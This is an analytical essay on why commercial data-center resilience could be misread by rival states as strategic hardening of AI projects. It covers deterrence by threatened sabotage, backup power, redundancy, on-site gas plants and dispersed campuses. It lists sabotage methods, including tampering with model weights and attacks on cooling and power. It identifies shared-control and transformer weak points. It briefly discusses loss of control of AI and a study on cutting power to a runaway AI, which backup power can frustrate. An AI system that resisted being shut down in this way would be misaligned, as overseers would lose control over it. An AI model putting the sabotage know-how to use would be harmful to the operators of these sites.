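# Commercial Data-Center Resilience Mistaken for Strategic Hardening

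## Why protecting a data center could alarm a rival

A data center is a building or campus full of computers that run around the clock. Its owner protects it against power cuts, broken equipment, storms and thieves because downtime and stolen hardware cost money. The largest data centers also train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and some strategists expect rival states to hold back each other's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. A state that relied on such a threat would look for signs that its rival was preparing to survive an attack. Backup generators, guards and a distant second site could look like such preparations, even though ordinary companies buy all of them.

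Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, is a convenient example because much of it is visible in the satellite images that the research institute Epoch AI uses to track it. The September 2025 entry in Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* lists cooling equipment and backup generators that look complete around the first building, and a finished electrical substation at the second. The first building began operating in April 2026. Epoch AI estimates that it cost $14.0 billion and draws 369 megawatts for its computers, and expects the campus to reach 2,263 megawatts and $85.7 billion in the second quarter of 2028. A fence around such an expensive site would be unsurprising. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* puts a second campus, several states away, at 636 megawatts. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is a likely user of both campuses.

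All of this has a business explanation. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, backup generators, typically diesel, take over when the main supply fails. Microsoft has joined the two campuses with a dedicated network, and its *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says the purpose is to let sites in different states train a new model together in weeks instead of months.

A suspicious analyst in a rival state could describe the same pictures as showing a project that can keep computing without its grid connection, and perhaps carry on at one campus after losing the other. Microsoft lists its own "AI Superintelligence Team" among the network's users. Ma (2026) reports in *Data centers could help determine who wins the next war* that a retired general thinks a shortage of computing power in wartime would be catastrophic. None of this shows that anyone built Fairwater to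 withstand an attack, but an analyst who already suspected this would find little in the images to rule it out.

Even friendly observers have misread this site. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes running the Wisconsin cooling units through a model for evaporative cooling towers and getting 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. The units turned out to be air-cooled condensers. The implausible result was a warning that an analyst would not get after counting the generators correctly but misunderstanding why they are there.

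### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

The suspicious reading matters because of an argument made in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, argues that a state would have two fears if a rival raced toward superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The rival might lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or it might keep control and use the AI to dominate every other state. Because either outcome would threaten the state's survival, they expect it to disable the project before finding out which would happen. Each side can expect this of the other, which should deter both from racing. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after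 the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

The means of disabling a project form a ladder, from quiet to violent:

1. Espionage: spies read the developer's internal messages and get into its staff's devices and its facilities.
2. Covert sabotage: insiders or hackers tamper with training data or with the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or make chips fail more often. Training is unpredictable even without interference, so a poor result need not look like an attack.
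3. Overt cyberattack: hackers delete code, or hit the cooling systems or a nearby power plant, and do not much mind who notices.
4. Physical attack on data centers or on the power plants that supply them. The authors think this is probably unnecessary.
5. Broader hostilities: strikes on many data centers at once, or threats against things that have nothing to do with AI.

The scheme depends on the projects staying vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues give no formula, but a simple one can illustrate this. Suppose a state would gain G from finishing its project and lose L if a rival disabled it, and sabotage succeeds with probability p. Racing is worthwhile if (1 − p)G is greater than pL, so the threat deters only while p is above G/(G + L). If G is nine times L, sabotage has to succeed more than 90% of the time. Protection that cut p from 95% to 85% would remove the deterrent, even though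 most attacks would still succeed. Real governments do not calculate like this, and a saboteur who fails can try again. Still, the larger the gain is relative to the loss, the less protection it takes to worry a rival.

The nuclear precedent in the paper also shows that a purely defensive measure can be threatening if it frees its owner to do what the other side fears. The superpowers saw that missile defenses could upset the balance between them, since a state that could block retaliation might feel free to strike first. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty therefore deliberately kept each side vulnerable.

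Barnett and Scher reach a similar condition from a less sympathetic position in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors an international halt to frontier AI. They describe a "Threat of Sabotage" scenario close to MAIM and worry that it stays stable only while states can see into each other's projects and interfere with them. Security would have to keep advanced models from terrorists and other non-state groups, yet be weak enough for a rival government to get in. A company that buys the best security it can afford has no reason to aim for that narrow range.

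Hendrycks and colleagues accept roughly that band. They want AI companies to protect themselves against well-resourced terrorists and disloyal employees, but argue that trying to keep out a superpower's spies would be self-defeating and would raise the risk of escalation. They also want large data centers in remote places, so that an attack would not endanger cities. But a remote compound can look sinister too. They warn that a government superintelligence project in the American desert would be easy to see by satellite and would "inevitably raise alarm". That alarm comes mostly from the project's declared aim. Satellite images cannot show a site's aim, so if it were undeclared, a rival would have to infer it from other evidence, including the site's protection.

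MAIM is meant both to describe how things already stand and to propose a way of keeping them stable, and critics dispute both. No government appears to have adopted it as policy by December 2026, though secret plans would not be visible. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, urges the United States to run an exercise on when and how it might stop China from developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across a wide variety of tasks.

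The press coverage was more heated than the think tank's own summary. Wilkins (2026) put the strikes in the headline, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*. A Chinese news item, 看看新闻's *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026), told its audience that the think tank had proposed "military strikes on Chinese data centers" and that the report's author wanted US agencies to assess what intelligence such a strike would need. So the idea of such a threat is circulating on both sides, whether or not any government has made one.

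### Burial and rumors

Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center against hypersonic missiles, so the obvious way to escape MAIM would be to build underground. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is close to hopeless. They estimate that an underground site would take three to five times as long to build as a standard one and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground would be a hard engineering problem, and adding ten times as many chips later would be prohibitively difficult. Hackers and disloyal insiders could still get in, and rivals would have years to sabotage the construction.

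The time and cost estimates for burying a data center come with no supporting calculation, and the cost now looks less prohibitive than the delay. Several hundred billion dollars is only a few times the $85.7 billion that Epoch AI projects for Fairwater Wisconsin, one company's above-ground campus. Epoch AI assumes the later Fairwater buildings take about two years to build. If burial takes three to five times as long, that is six to ten years, a very long time in a race. The argument also covers only full burial. Extra guards, spare power and a second site cost far less and would help against some rungs of the escalation ladder, though they would not stop a missile.

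The paper argues that fortifying huge data centers is prohibitively hard, but adds that "rumors alone can spark fears" that a rival is about to take the gamble anyway. It quickly moves on to suggest that states formally agree not to fortify, which they have not done. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) saw little sign in June of an AI arms control agreement, although CNAS notes that the American and Chinese leaders had discussed AI in Beijing in May and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

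A false rumor could be enough to provoke an attack, a consequence the paper does not develop. Under the paper's account, a state can expect to have its project disabled if "any" rival believes the project poses an unacceptable risk. A government that wrongly concluded that a commercial campus could withstand sabotage might attack it early, while it still thought it could. It might also speed up its own AI program or start hardening its own sites, which would give the other side a real reason to worry. All of this could happen even if no data center had been hardened to begin with. Because one mistaken government is enough, the risk grows with the number of rivals. If four rivals each had an independent 5% chance of misreading a site, the chance that at least one would misread it would be about 19%.

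Real hardening is so impractical that a competent intelligence service should need a great deal of evidence before believing in it. This is probably the best reason to expect that most data centers will never alarm anyone. But it is a stronger reason to dismiss rumors of buried supercomputers than to dismiss the suspicion that a rival has taken cheaper steps, which are practical. A government that thinks its survival is at stake may also think even a small probability is worth acting on. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. In both cases the temptation was to act before the opportunity passed.

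### Resilience, hardening and two kinds of error

Commercial resilience is design that keeps a data center running through equipment faults, grid failures, weather, accidents and crime. Companies pay for it because downtime and theft cost money. Strategic hardening is meant to let an AI project survive deliberate attack or sabotage by a rival state, and so weaken that rival's threat. The two differ in what they are meant to withstand, but their physical effects overlap, sometimes completely.

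Backup power is the clearest case. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) asked whether American authorities could stop a runaway AI system by cutting its electricity. One obstacle they found was on-site backup power, which had kept data centers running in two recent events when their grid connection was severed. A foreign saboteur who knocked out a power plant would face the same obstacle. Commercial resilience can therefore make some sabotage harder in fact as well as in appearance, even if no one intended it.

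Why a company installed backup generators may not matter to a rival planning an attack, because the generators are there either way and the saboteur needs another target, such as the cooling system. Intent matters when the rival is judging what the other side is up to. A company that expects storms and grid failures will buy generators whatever its government is planning. Protection against a rival state suggests that somebody expects an attack, and under MAIM a natural explanation is that the project is of the kind that invites one. A rival that infers a dangerous plan from the generators will be alarmed, but the inference fails if the protection was commercial.

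An observer can raise a false alarm by concluding that an ordinary site is strategically hardened, or can miss a site that really is hardened. A government that takes the MAIM argument seriously will dread a miss, because the paper describes what might follow as a threat to national survival. A false alarm first harms the owner and users of an ordinary data center, and then everyone if the victim retaliates.

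Whether a site is hardened against a state is a separate question from why it was hardened. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* recounts how Iranian drones damaged three Amazon sites in the Middle East in March 2026. Suppose the owner of a Gulf data center that only processes bank payments reinforced its roof in response. The site would be protected against a state, but the protection would have nothing to do with a bid for AI dominance. Conversely, a project that rivals would have every reason to fear could sit in a standard building with standard generators. Mistaking commercial resilience for strategic hardening is an error about whether the site is hardened against a state at all. A government that makes this error will then look for a strategic motive behind equipment that the owner bought to deal with power outages.

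## How commercial data centers are built to keep running

A conventional data center should keep every computer running when it loses its grid connection. *Datacenter Anatomy Part 1* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball, 2024) describes the usual sequence. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS), made up of batteries and the electronics that convert their output, takes over the load within about 10 milliseconds. Meanwhile, the diesel generators start and reach full capacity after about 60 seconds, and an automatic transfer switch moves the building onto them. The batteries typically last 5 to 10 minutes, much longer than the generators should need, because a diesel engine does not always start on the first try.

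From then on, the limit is fuel. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that sites usually store enough for 24 to 48 hours at full load, while Latitude Media's *The data center boom is a diesel generator boom* gives up to 96 hours. After that, the operator depends on tanker trucks, which other customers in the same blackout will also want. Lawrence (2026) recounts in *Resiliency will be re-examined, but few will compromise* that when Spain lost power in 2025, Airbus's data center in Madrid ran critically short of diesel because suppliers could not keep up. Diesel engines are also cheap to buy but expensive to fuel, which is why the textbook chapter *Diesel Generators* recommends them for backup and not for continuous supply. A diesel fleet can keep a site running for a few days but is poorly suited to an outage lasting months.

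A large data center may have 20 or more 3-megawatt generators, each about as powerful as a locomotive engine. By the end of 2025, Virginia, the world's largest data-center market, had issued permits for over 10,500 data-center generators with a combined capacity of 27 gigawatts, according to Latitude Media.

Cooling also has to survive the handover to backup power, since computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat. In 2007 a truck hit a transformer and cut the power to a Dallas data center. The site had a backup generator, but two chillers failed to restart and the company had to take customers' servers offline, according to MSP Channel's *Why physical data centre security is as important now as ever*. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues say that cooling failures are less common than electrical ones but usually more disruptive. Amazon Web Services' *Availability* gives the general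 rule that when a service needs several things at once, their availabilities multiply. If a service and the two others it depends on each work 99.99% of the time on their own, the service will work about 99.97% of the time.

### Spare equipment, tiers and zones

Redundancy means having spare equipment or supply paths that take over when one fails. Engineers use N for the amount of equipment that the full load requires. If a site needs ten transformers, N is ten, N+1 is eleven and 2N is twenty, usually arranged as two complete systems. Large cloud companies often choose something in between, such as four power systems of which any three can carry the load. In *Global Data Center Survey 2026*, Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) asked operators what level of redundancy was most common in their power equipment, and 44% said 2N and 40% said N+1.

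The survey comes from the Uptime Institute, a company that also certifies data centers at four levels. The table combines the definitions in the institute's *Tier Certification* with a summary by the engineering company Siemens of the equipment requirements.

| Tier | Equipment | Main power paths | Maintenance | Effect of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: basic capacity | N | One | Whole site shuts down | Stops or disrupts the site |
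| II: redundant components | N+1 | One | Whole site shuts down | A failed component may disrupt the site; a failed power path will |
| III: concurrently maintainable | N+1 | One active, one alternate | Site keeps running | An equipment failure or operator error can still disrupt the site |
| IV: fault tolerant | N left after any failure | Two, both active | Site keeps running | No single failure disrupts the site |

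Most data centers are built to Tier III. In DatacenterDynamics' *Understanding data center tier classifications*, Matt Stansberry of the Uptime Institute says this is because electrical equipment needs frequent maintenance and is dangerous to work on while live. A second power path lets technicians switch off whatever they are repairing. Tier IV adds cooling that continues while the generators start, and compartments that limit the damage from one major fault, according to RackSolutions' *Uptime Institute’s Data Center Tier Classification System*. Under the standard, the compartments are meant to contain accidents, though a wall between two sets of switchgear might also limit the damage from a small bomb.

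Cloud companies also build in redundancy at the scale of a city. An availability zone is one or more data centers with their own power, cooling and network connections, and a cloud region contains several zones. AWS's *Availability Zones* describes them as up to 60 miles apart, far enough that one flood, tornado or power failure should not hit two of them, but close enough to keep copies of data synchronized within milliseconds. AWS also staggers its software updates so that a bad one does not reach every zone at once. A customer who pays to run in two zones can stay online if a whole building fails.

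The motive for all this spending is commercial, since outages are expensive. In the survey by Donnellan and colleagues, 47% of operators had suffered an outage with some impact in the past three years, down from 74% in 2020. Among those whose worst outage was at least significant, 71% put its cost at $100,000 or more, and 19% at over $1 million. Power was the main cause of 56% of operators' most recent outages with an impact. The cost and cause figures come from only 77 and 85 operators respectively, so they could easily be off by several percentage points.

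The Uptime Institute expects a resilient site to cope without the grid, so it counts the failure to cope as the cause of an outage, not the loss of grid power. In the *Annual outage analysis 2026*, Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk (2026) asked operators about the common root causes of serious power-related outages. Operators could choose up to three, and 39% chose UPS failures, 34% the transfer switch from the utility and 28% generators. Many outages therefore start in the equipment meant to prevent them. In the 2026 survey, 89% of operators who had had an outage thought better management, processes or configuration would have prevented it. A satellite image can show that a site has a full set of generators, but it gives little indication of whether they will start.

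### Independent faults and common ones

Suppose a data center has two power supplies, and each works 99.9% of the time. One supply alone would be down for about 8 hours and 45 minutes a year. If the two fail independently, both are down together only 0.1% × 0.1% of the time, which means 99.9999% availability, or about 32 seconds of downtime a year. Doubling the equipment cuts downtime by a factor of a thousand, so redundancy is well worth buying.

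But suppose that some shared event, such as a flood in a room that both supplies pass through, disables both for one ten-thousandth of the time. Brooker (2023), in *Exponential Value at Linear Cost*, gives the formula. With N hosts (or, here, supplies) of availability A inside something shared that has availability D, the whole system's availability is

D × (1 − (1 − A)^N).

With D at 99.99%, A at 99.9% and two supplies, availability is about 99.99%, or 53 minutes of downtime a year. The shared event causes nearly all of that downtime, so a third supply would reduce it by only about half a minute.

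The International Atomic Energy Agency defines common-cause failures as failures of multiple components that share a root cause. They occur even where safety rules are strict. *Common-Cause Failure Event Insights* (Wierman, Rasmuson and Stockton, 2003) draws on two decades of such failures among emergency diesel generators at American nuclear plants. Sometimes the backup equipment is itself the shared cause. In 2025, a lithium-ion battery overheated while workers were removing it from a South Korean government computing facility, starting a fire that disrupted hundreds of systems, including emergency services, and permanently destroyed hundreds of terabytes of data.

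Engineers who choose redundancy rely on common-cause failures being rare, but a saboteur would try to cause one. If an attacker has an even chance of disabling the controls that all the generators share, then D is 50%, and the site has at best an even chance of staying up, however many generators it has. The arithmetic that shows 2N to be so reliable against broken parts is therefore almost useless for predicting how a site would fare against an intelligent enemy.

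Backup generators still help if the attacker hits only the grid connection, but the emergency may last much longer than one caused by a storm. High-voltage transformers are generally custom-made and take more than a year to deliver, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. A site that has lost its only transformers has two days of diesel to cover a repair that could take a year. A spare would solve the problem unless the attacker also hit it, and it may be stored in the same yard.

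### Fences, guards and blast-resistant windows

Ordinary physical security is meant to guard against people on foot or in vehicles. *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026) lists blast-proof windows, doors that resist forced entry, cameras, fences and vehicle barriers. Some sites have added surveillance drones and patrol robots. John Bekisz, a vice president at the security consultancy Guidepost, told Jones that operators had long worried about terrorists with car bombs and smuggled explosives, while protection against missiles "has not been the top priority". A company may therefore install blast-proof windows without ever having considered an attack by a foreign military.

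*Data centre physical perimeter and building risks for owners*, guidance from Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), recommends different defences against forced and covert entry. Against thieves and terrorists, who use force, the owner should deter, detect and delay. Visible security persuades some attackers to go elsewhere, sensors detect the others early, and strong doors and fences only have to delay them until somebody responds. Against spies, who want to get in and out unnoticed, delay matters less than detection, so the guidance puts barriers, access control and sensors as close as possible to the thing being protected. It also recommends grilles on any duct large enough for a person to crawl through, and locks on the covers of cable pits.

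The guidance names states among the threats that an owner should understand, which makes it harder to separate criminal threats neatly from government ones. An ordinary company may have good reason to guard its customers' data against foreign spies. It may also follow NPSA's advice to keep sensitive design details off public planning websites. Neither precaution amounts to strategic hardening, though the second could look like concealment to a suspicious outsider.

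NPSA does not prescribe a fixed level of security. A company that owns a data center for its own use sets the level from its own risk assessment, while one that rents out space should choose a level that meets its customers' expectations and helps attract new ones. Two neighboring sites could therefore have very different fences if only one has a bank as a tenant.

### Why AI training can manage with less

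Customers notice if a cloud site that hosts payment services stops for ten minutes. A site training an AI model can often stop that long without customers noticing, because nobody is using the model yet. The training software regularly saves a copy of the unfinished model, called a checkpoint. After an interruption, the computers resume from the last checkpoint and redo any work lost since then.

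Companies that specialize in renting out AI chips have taken advantage of this. In *Building AI data centres at half the cost*, Loizeau (2026) estimates that their purpose-built sites cost about half as much per megawatt as conventional cloud facilities. Part of the saving comes from denser racks and simpler cooling, and part comes from less redundancy. These companies reserve batteries and generators for equipment whose failure could lose data or disrupt the whole site, such as storage and networking. Where the grid is reliable, their sites often don't have enough diesel generators to power the AI chips.

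Interruptions are routine in large training runs because chips and cables fail often. *Checkmate* (2025) cites Meta's Llama 3 training run, in which Meta reported 419 failures on about 16,000 chips. With a checkpoint every 30 minutes, each failure wastes an average of 15 minutes of work, or 4,096 chip-hours across the cluster. The total waste is worth as much as $15 million at Google's cloud prices.

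Failures come faster at larger scale. *PHOENIX* (2026), citing *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), reports that with around 100,000 chips, something fails about every 18 minutes and the usual recovery stalls the entire job for about 10 minutes. Checkpoints are commonly saved every 100 training steps of about 20 seconds each, or about every 33 minutes. A run that went back to its last checkpoint after every failure would make hardly any progress, so researchers have been developing ways to swap in working machines while the job continues. Swapping does not help when the whole site loses power, and the operator then has to restart everything from a stored checkpoint.

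The amount of work this wastes depends on how often the operator saves checkpoints. *Checkmate*'s half-hour interval is typical of published large runs, according to *FFTrainer* (2025), which also cites a case in which just re-establishing communication among 2,048 chips took 1,000 seconds. On a much smaller cluster of 504 chips, *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) measured an average loss of 0.98 hours over 23 abnormal stops, with checkpoints about 2.2 hours apart for part of the run. Saving checkpoints took up less than 0.6% of the time there, so saving more often would have added little delay.

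### The price of an interruption

Whether backup is worth buying for AI chips can then be calculated. Suppose a cluster has 100,000 chips and a chip-hour is worth $2, so an idle hour costs $200,000. If a power failure wastes 15 minutes of work and the restart takes another 15, even a momentary failure costs $100,000, and a one-hour outage costs $300,000 in all.

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues calculated that 20,840 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common model in 2024, need about 25.9 megawatts, so 100,000 would need about 124 megawatts. Lawrence says that full backup for campuses above 100 megawatts often costs tens of millions of dollars to install. The table below uses $30 million as an example and assumes that each grid failure is a separate one-hour outage.

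| Grid availability | Downtime a year | Cost of interruptions a year | Time for $30 million of backup to pay for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | About 87 hours | $26 million | About 1 year |
| 99.9% | About 8.8 hours | $2.6 million | About 11 years |
| 99.99% | About 53 minutes | $260,000 | More than 100 years |

The generators are clearly worth buying on a poor grid but close to a waste of money on an excellent one. The table also leaves out the cost of maintaining and testing them, work that Lawrence calls increasingly laborious. The middle row depends heavily on what a chip-hour is worth, so two sensible companies with the same chips could reach opposite decisions. At the nearly $9 per chip-hour implied by the $15 million in *Checkmate*, backup on a 99.9% grid would pay for itself in under three years.

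Microsoft announced in *Infinite scale* (November 2025) that it had picked its Atlanta site for the dependable grid supply, and could therefore do without on-site generation, UPS systems and duplicate power feeds for its AI chips. It said this achieved "4×9 availability at 3×9 cost", meaning 99.99% availability for the price of 99.9%, and also got the site running sooner. Epoch AI estimates that the campus cost $24.1 billion. Spread over an assumed five years of use, that is about $550,000 for an hour of idle time, so the 53 minutes of downtime a year that 99.99% availability allows would waste roughly half a million dollars, before counting restarts. Even at one of the world's most expensive computing sites, that loss is small compared with the cost of a fleet of generators.

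Microsoft's statement covers the AI chips but not what protects the data storage, networking and cooling. The site has some batteries, but Microsoft says they are there to smooth the power swings that large training jobs cause. They are not meant to keep the site running during a blackout.

### When backup is still worth having

Lawrence thinks few builders will follow this example, because the computers cost so much more than the power equipment that any long outage is expensive. Cryptocurrency miners have already had costly outages. In early 2024 Applied Digital, which has since moved into AI, lost more than $60 million of production to prolonged outages at data centers without redundant power. Lawrence also expects many large AI sites to generate their own main supply, where an extra engine costs relatively little. Lawrence is research director of a company that certifies resilient data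 centers and so has an interest in this conclusion, but Applied Digital did lose the money. Its loss was about twice the example price of backup in the table above.

The table assumes short outages, and long ones change the answer. *Resiliency Requirements for AI training Deployments* (O'Neil, 2025) summarizes a discussion among data-center managers from ten organizations, who noted that a site below Tier III could face weeks of downtime or reduced capacity during necessary maintenance. At $200,000 an hour, two weeks of complete downtime would cost $67 million. The managers also thought that building-level resilience could be critical for a company whose strategy depends on getting results quickly. For a developer trying to release a model before its competitors, the lost weeks may be worth far more than the rental price of the chips.

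They also warned that a model could be lost if an entire site went down, forcing the company to start again. That seems too pessimistic for an ordinary power cut, since a checkpoint on disk survives without electricity. The worry is fair for a fire like the one in South Korea, if the company keeps every copy in the same building.

Operators also buy backup because they have users to serve. O'Neil reports that the managers agreed resilience becomes more critical once a model is serving people, and Loizeau expects that some of the low-cost sites will need retrofits if their owners start using them for this. A bare training site could therefore add generators years after it opened, only because it had acquired customers. Donnellan and colleagues say that some large AI sites were built quickly on the model of cryptocurrency mines, with relatively low resilience, but that more recent evidence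 suggests a trend toward the more resilient Tier III.

Protection at commercial data centers ranges from a bank's fault-tolerant site, with two of everything, to the Atlanta campus, where tens of billions of dollars' worth of equipment depends largely on the local grid. Satellite images cannot show whether the backup generators at Fairwater Wisconsin can power the AI chips or only the equipment around them. Before concluding that a site has more protection than a business would buy, an analyst would need to know what the site does, how reliable its local grid is and who is waiting for its results.

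## Ordinary business choices that resemble strategic protection

Developers of some of the largest new AI data centers build gas-fired power plants on site as the main source of electricity, and connect to the grid later or not at all. A state that hoped to stop an AI project by blacking out the surrounding region could easily mistake this for a countermeasure.

### Private power plants

The industry calls a power plant on the customer's side of the grid meter "behind-the-meter". Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid*, an analysis from the research firm Cleanview, found 59 U.S. data centers planning about 90 gigawatts of their own generation, more than a quarter of all planned U.S. data-center capacity. By October 2026, developers had announced more than 100 on-site gas plants totaling over 115 gigawatts, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology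 Review.

Most of this capacity does not exist yet. Thomas found only about 2 gigawatts running in mid-2026, and 60% of the planned capacity had only been announced or was in early planning. However, Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, counted only binding equipment orders and still got 75 gigawatts. Many of these plants will supply power alongside the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* cites a risk-analysis firm that tracks just 12 projects, totaling 10.6 gigawatts, where on-site power is the primary supply.

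The equipment can look military. One popular model is a 35-megawatt turbine derived from a ship's engine and mounted on a trailer, which GE Vernova says it can install in 14 days. Some of the gas engines on order can start without outside electricity, as a site would need to do if the whole grid collapsed.

Companies usually buy all this because they don't want to wait for a grid connection. Thomas reports that a connection in northern Virginia can take seven years, and that the queue of large customers in Texas grew from 63 to about 226 gigawatts in less than a year. Waiting is expensive. In one deal, Microsoft is paying the cloud company Nebius $17.4 billion over five years for 300 megawatts of AI computing, or $11.6 million per megawatt per year. Holbrook and colleagues put the cost of a power plant for a one-gigawatt site at about $5 billion. At Microsoft's price, opening such a site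 six months early would bring in $5.8 billion, more than the plant cost, though the owner would have other bills too. Holbrook and colleagues assume that a company selling the use of its own AI model earns revenue of $100 billion per gigawatt per year, which would cover the cost of the plant in under three weeks.

Air-permit rules offer an equally ordinary explanation for the trailers. Mississippi let Elon Musk's company xAI run trailer-mounted turbines for up to 12 months without an air permit because the state considered them temporary. Opponents are challenging that decision in federal court.

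The developers' reliability targets are better evidence of what they want. Holbrook and colleagues have seen off-grid projects that plan for 99% or 99.9% availability and expect a later grid connection to cut the remaining downtime by 90%. These developers expect their sites to be less reliable without the grid, at least at first, and have accepted this in order to open sooner, which they probably would not do if they were preparing for a siege.

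Results so far have been mixed. In 2026 New Mexico's top land official rejected a gas pipeline for Project Jupiter, a campus of about 2.5 gigawatts for Oracle and OpenAI. The rejection could contribute to a delay of years. A week later, a small off-grid data center in Virginia lost its turbines for 24 hours and ran on diesel. Axios cites reports that power and cooling problems took OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, offline for days at a time.

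The effect of on-site power during an attack depends on how the site connects to the grid. The first three rows below use Holbrook and colleagues' examples of a data center that needs 1,000 megawatts. The last row adds an off-grid site for comparison. The table excludes batteries and diesel backup.

| Arrangement | Own plant | Grid import limit | Supply after losing the grid | Supply after losing the plant |
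|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly grid | 250 MW | 1,000 MW | 250 MW | 1,000 MW |
| Mainly own plant, large grid connection | 1,200 MW | 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW |
| Mainly own plant, small grid connection | 1,200 MW | 250 MW | 1,000 MW | 250 MW |
| Off-grid | 1,200 MW | None | 1,000 MW | None |

The off-grid site can keep running through an attack on the grid, as a suspicious analyst would point out. But its power comes from a plant beside the computers instead of a grid spread over several states, which gives an attacker a more concentrated target. The plant also usually depends on a gas pipeline, and Project Jupiter's trouble suggests how serious that dependence is.

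Using many small gas engines gives a data center some protection against sabotage. OpenAI's Frontier campus in Texas is due to get 620 of them, so losing a dozen would have little effect, though losing the gas supply would stop them all. Developers buy small engines partly because some buyers of the largest turbines must wait until the early 2030s, and partly because a spare small engine costs less than a spare large one.

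The second row of the table is the only one in which the site can lose either power source and still run at full power, and many off-grid projects may be moving toward that arrangement. Thomas calls the pattern "behind the meter now, grid later". Meta's data center in El Paso will run for its first five years on 813 gas generators with no grid connection, after which the local utility will probably seek approval to connect the generators to the grid. Once a site has a full grid connection, its gas engines can replace the usual diesel backup. An analyst who watched such a site for several years would see it become steadily harder to black out, but only because the utility had connected it to the grid.

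### Training across distant campuses

Limits on local power also explain why companies spread their largest AI projects over several places. Microsoft says it built the second Fairwater campus so far from the first because of where land and power were available, and that spreading the work had become necessary at this scale. The two campuses are about 700 miles apart, according to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer*. That is far more than the 60 miles or less between a cloud company's availability zones, and it would also make sense as protection against missiles.

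Whether dispersal protects a project depends on how the project divides its work. If one training job runs on two campuses, the chips have to keep exchanging results, and Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, says that a slow link anywhere leaves the rest idle. If an attacker has a 30% chance of disabling each campus, independently, a job that needs both would have a 1 − 0.7², or 51%, chance of being stopped. A job that could continue on either would have a 0.3², or 9%, chance. Depending on the software, two campuses can therefore make a project easier or harder to interrupt than a single campus would.

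Data Center Frontier describes a division of labor closer to the second case. Pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of text and other data, would normally stay on one campus because its chips communicate so intensively. Reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks and is rewarded for doing them well, tolerates delay better and could run on the other campus. If Wisconsin ran short of power or cooling, some jobs could move to Atlanta, and the network would carry copies of checkpoints between the two. This account goes further than Microsoft's own, and the trade site produced it partly with an AI writing tool, but the engineering it describes is plausible.

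If it is correct, the project could continue after losing a campus, but more slowly. Epoch AI's estimates give the first Wisconsin building a little over a third of the two sites' combined power. If a training run using all of that power had four weeks left when Atlanta was lost, it would need about eleven weeks to finish in the Wisconsin building. That delay might be enough for an attacker. Still, a spare campus with a recent checkpoint protects against losing everything better than any roof or fence would, whatever the reason for building it.

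### Remote land and separate buildings

Developers looking for power and space often choose sites far from cities. Thomas found that five states account for 83% of the planned on-site generation, and that the leading states tend to have nearby gas fields and rules that favor fast construction. Texas has both. Pennsylvania's two projects are in the country's most productive gas region, and Wyoming offers cheap power and no corporate income tax. Public hostility probably also makes empty land more attractive. Cook (2026) reports in *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* that about three in five American adults polled in August 2026 opposed new data centers in their area.

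Building data centers in remote places resembles military practice, since the superpowers also put their missile silos and command posts far from large cities. Hendrycks and colleagues cite that precedent, which they call "city avoidance", when they recommend remote data centers. A state that took their advice would be trying to make MAIM less dangerous, but a rival could mistake the remote location for an attempt to escape MAIM.

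Distance from a city gives a data center very little protection against a government. It gives guards a clearer view and makes it harder for strangers to loiter, so it may help against spies on foot. But it does not stop a missile, and a government can more easily order an attack that would kill few bystanders. In that respect a remote site is more exposed than one in a suburb, and an analyst who treats remoteness as evidence of hardening may be counting a weakness as a protection.

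xAI's Colossus 2 data center is in Memphis, Tennessee, and its power plant is a few hundred meters away, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. According to Holbrook and colleagues, the advantage of this arrangement is that Mississippi decides on the air permit, rather than the Tennessee county that had permitted xAI's earlier turbines. In March 2026 Mississippi's permit board unanimously approved 41 permanent turbines there. The separation could be mistaken for a way to keep one bomb from hitting both.

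### Mines, tunnels and old bunkers

Underground data centers look the most alarming of these choices, but companies have run them for years. In Boyers, Pennsylvania, the document-storage company Iron Mountain has a data center about 220 feet down in a former limestone mine. The mine also holds film archives and the federal government's paper files on retiring employees. The rock keeps out fire and storms, and cool water from the mine helps cool the computers.

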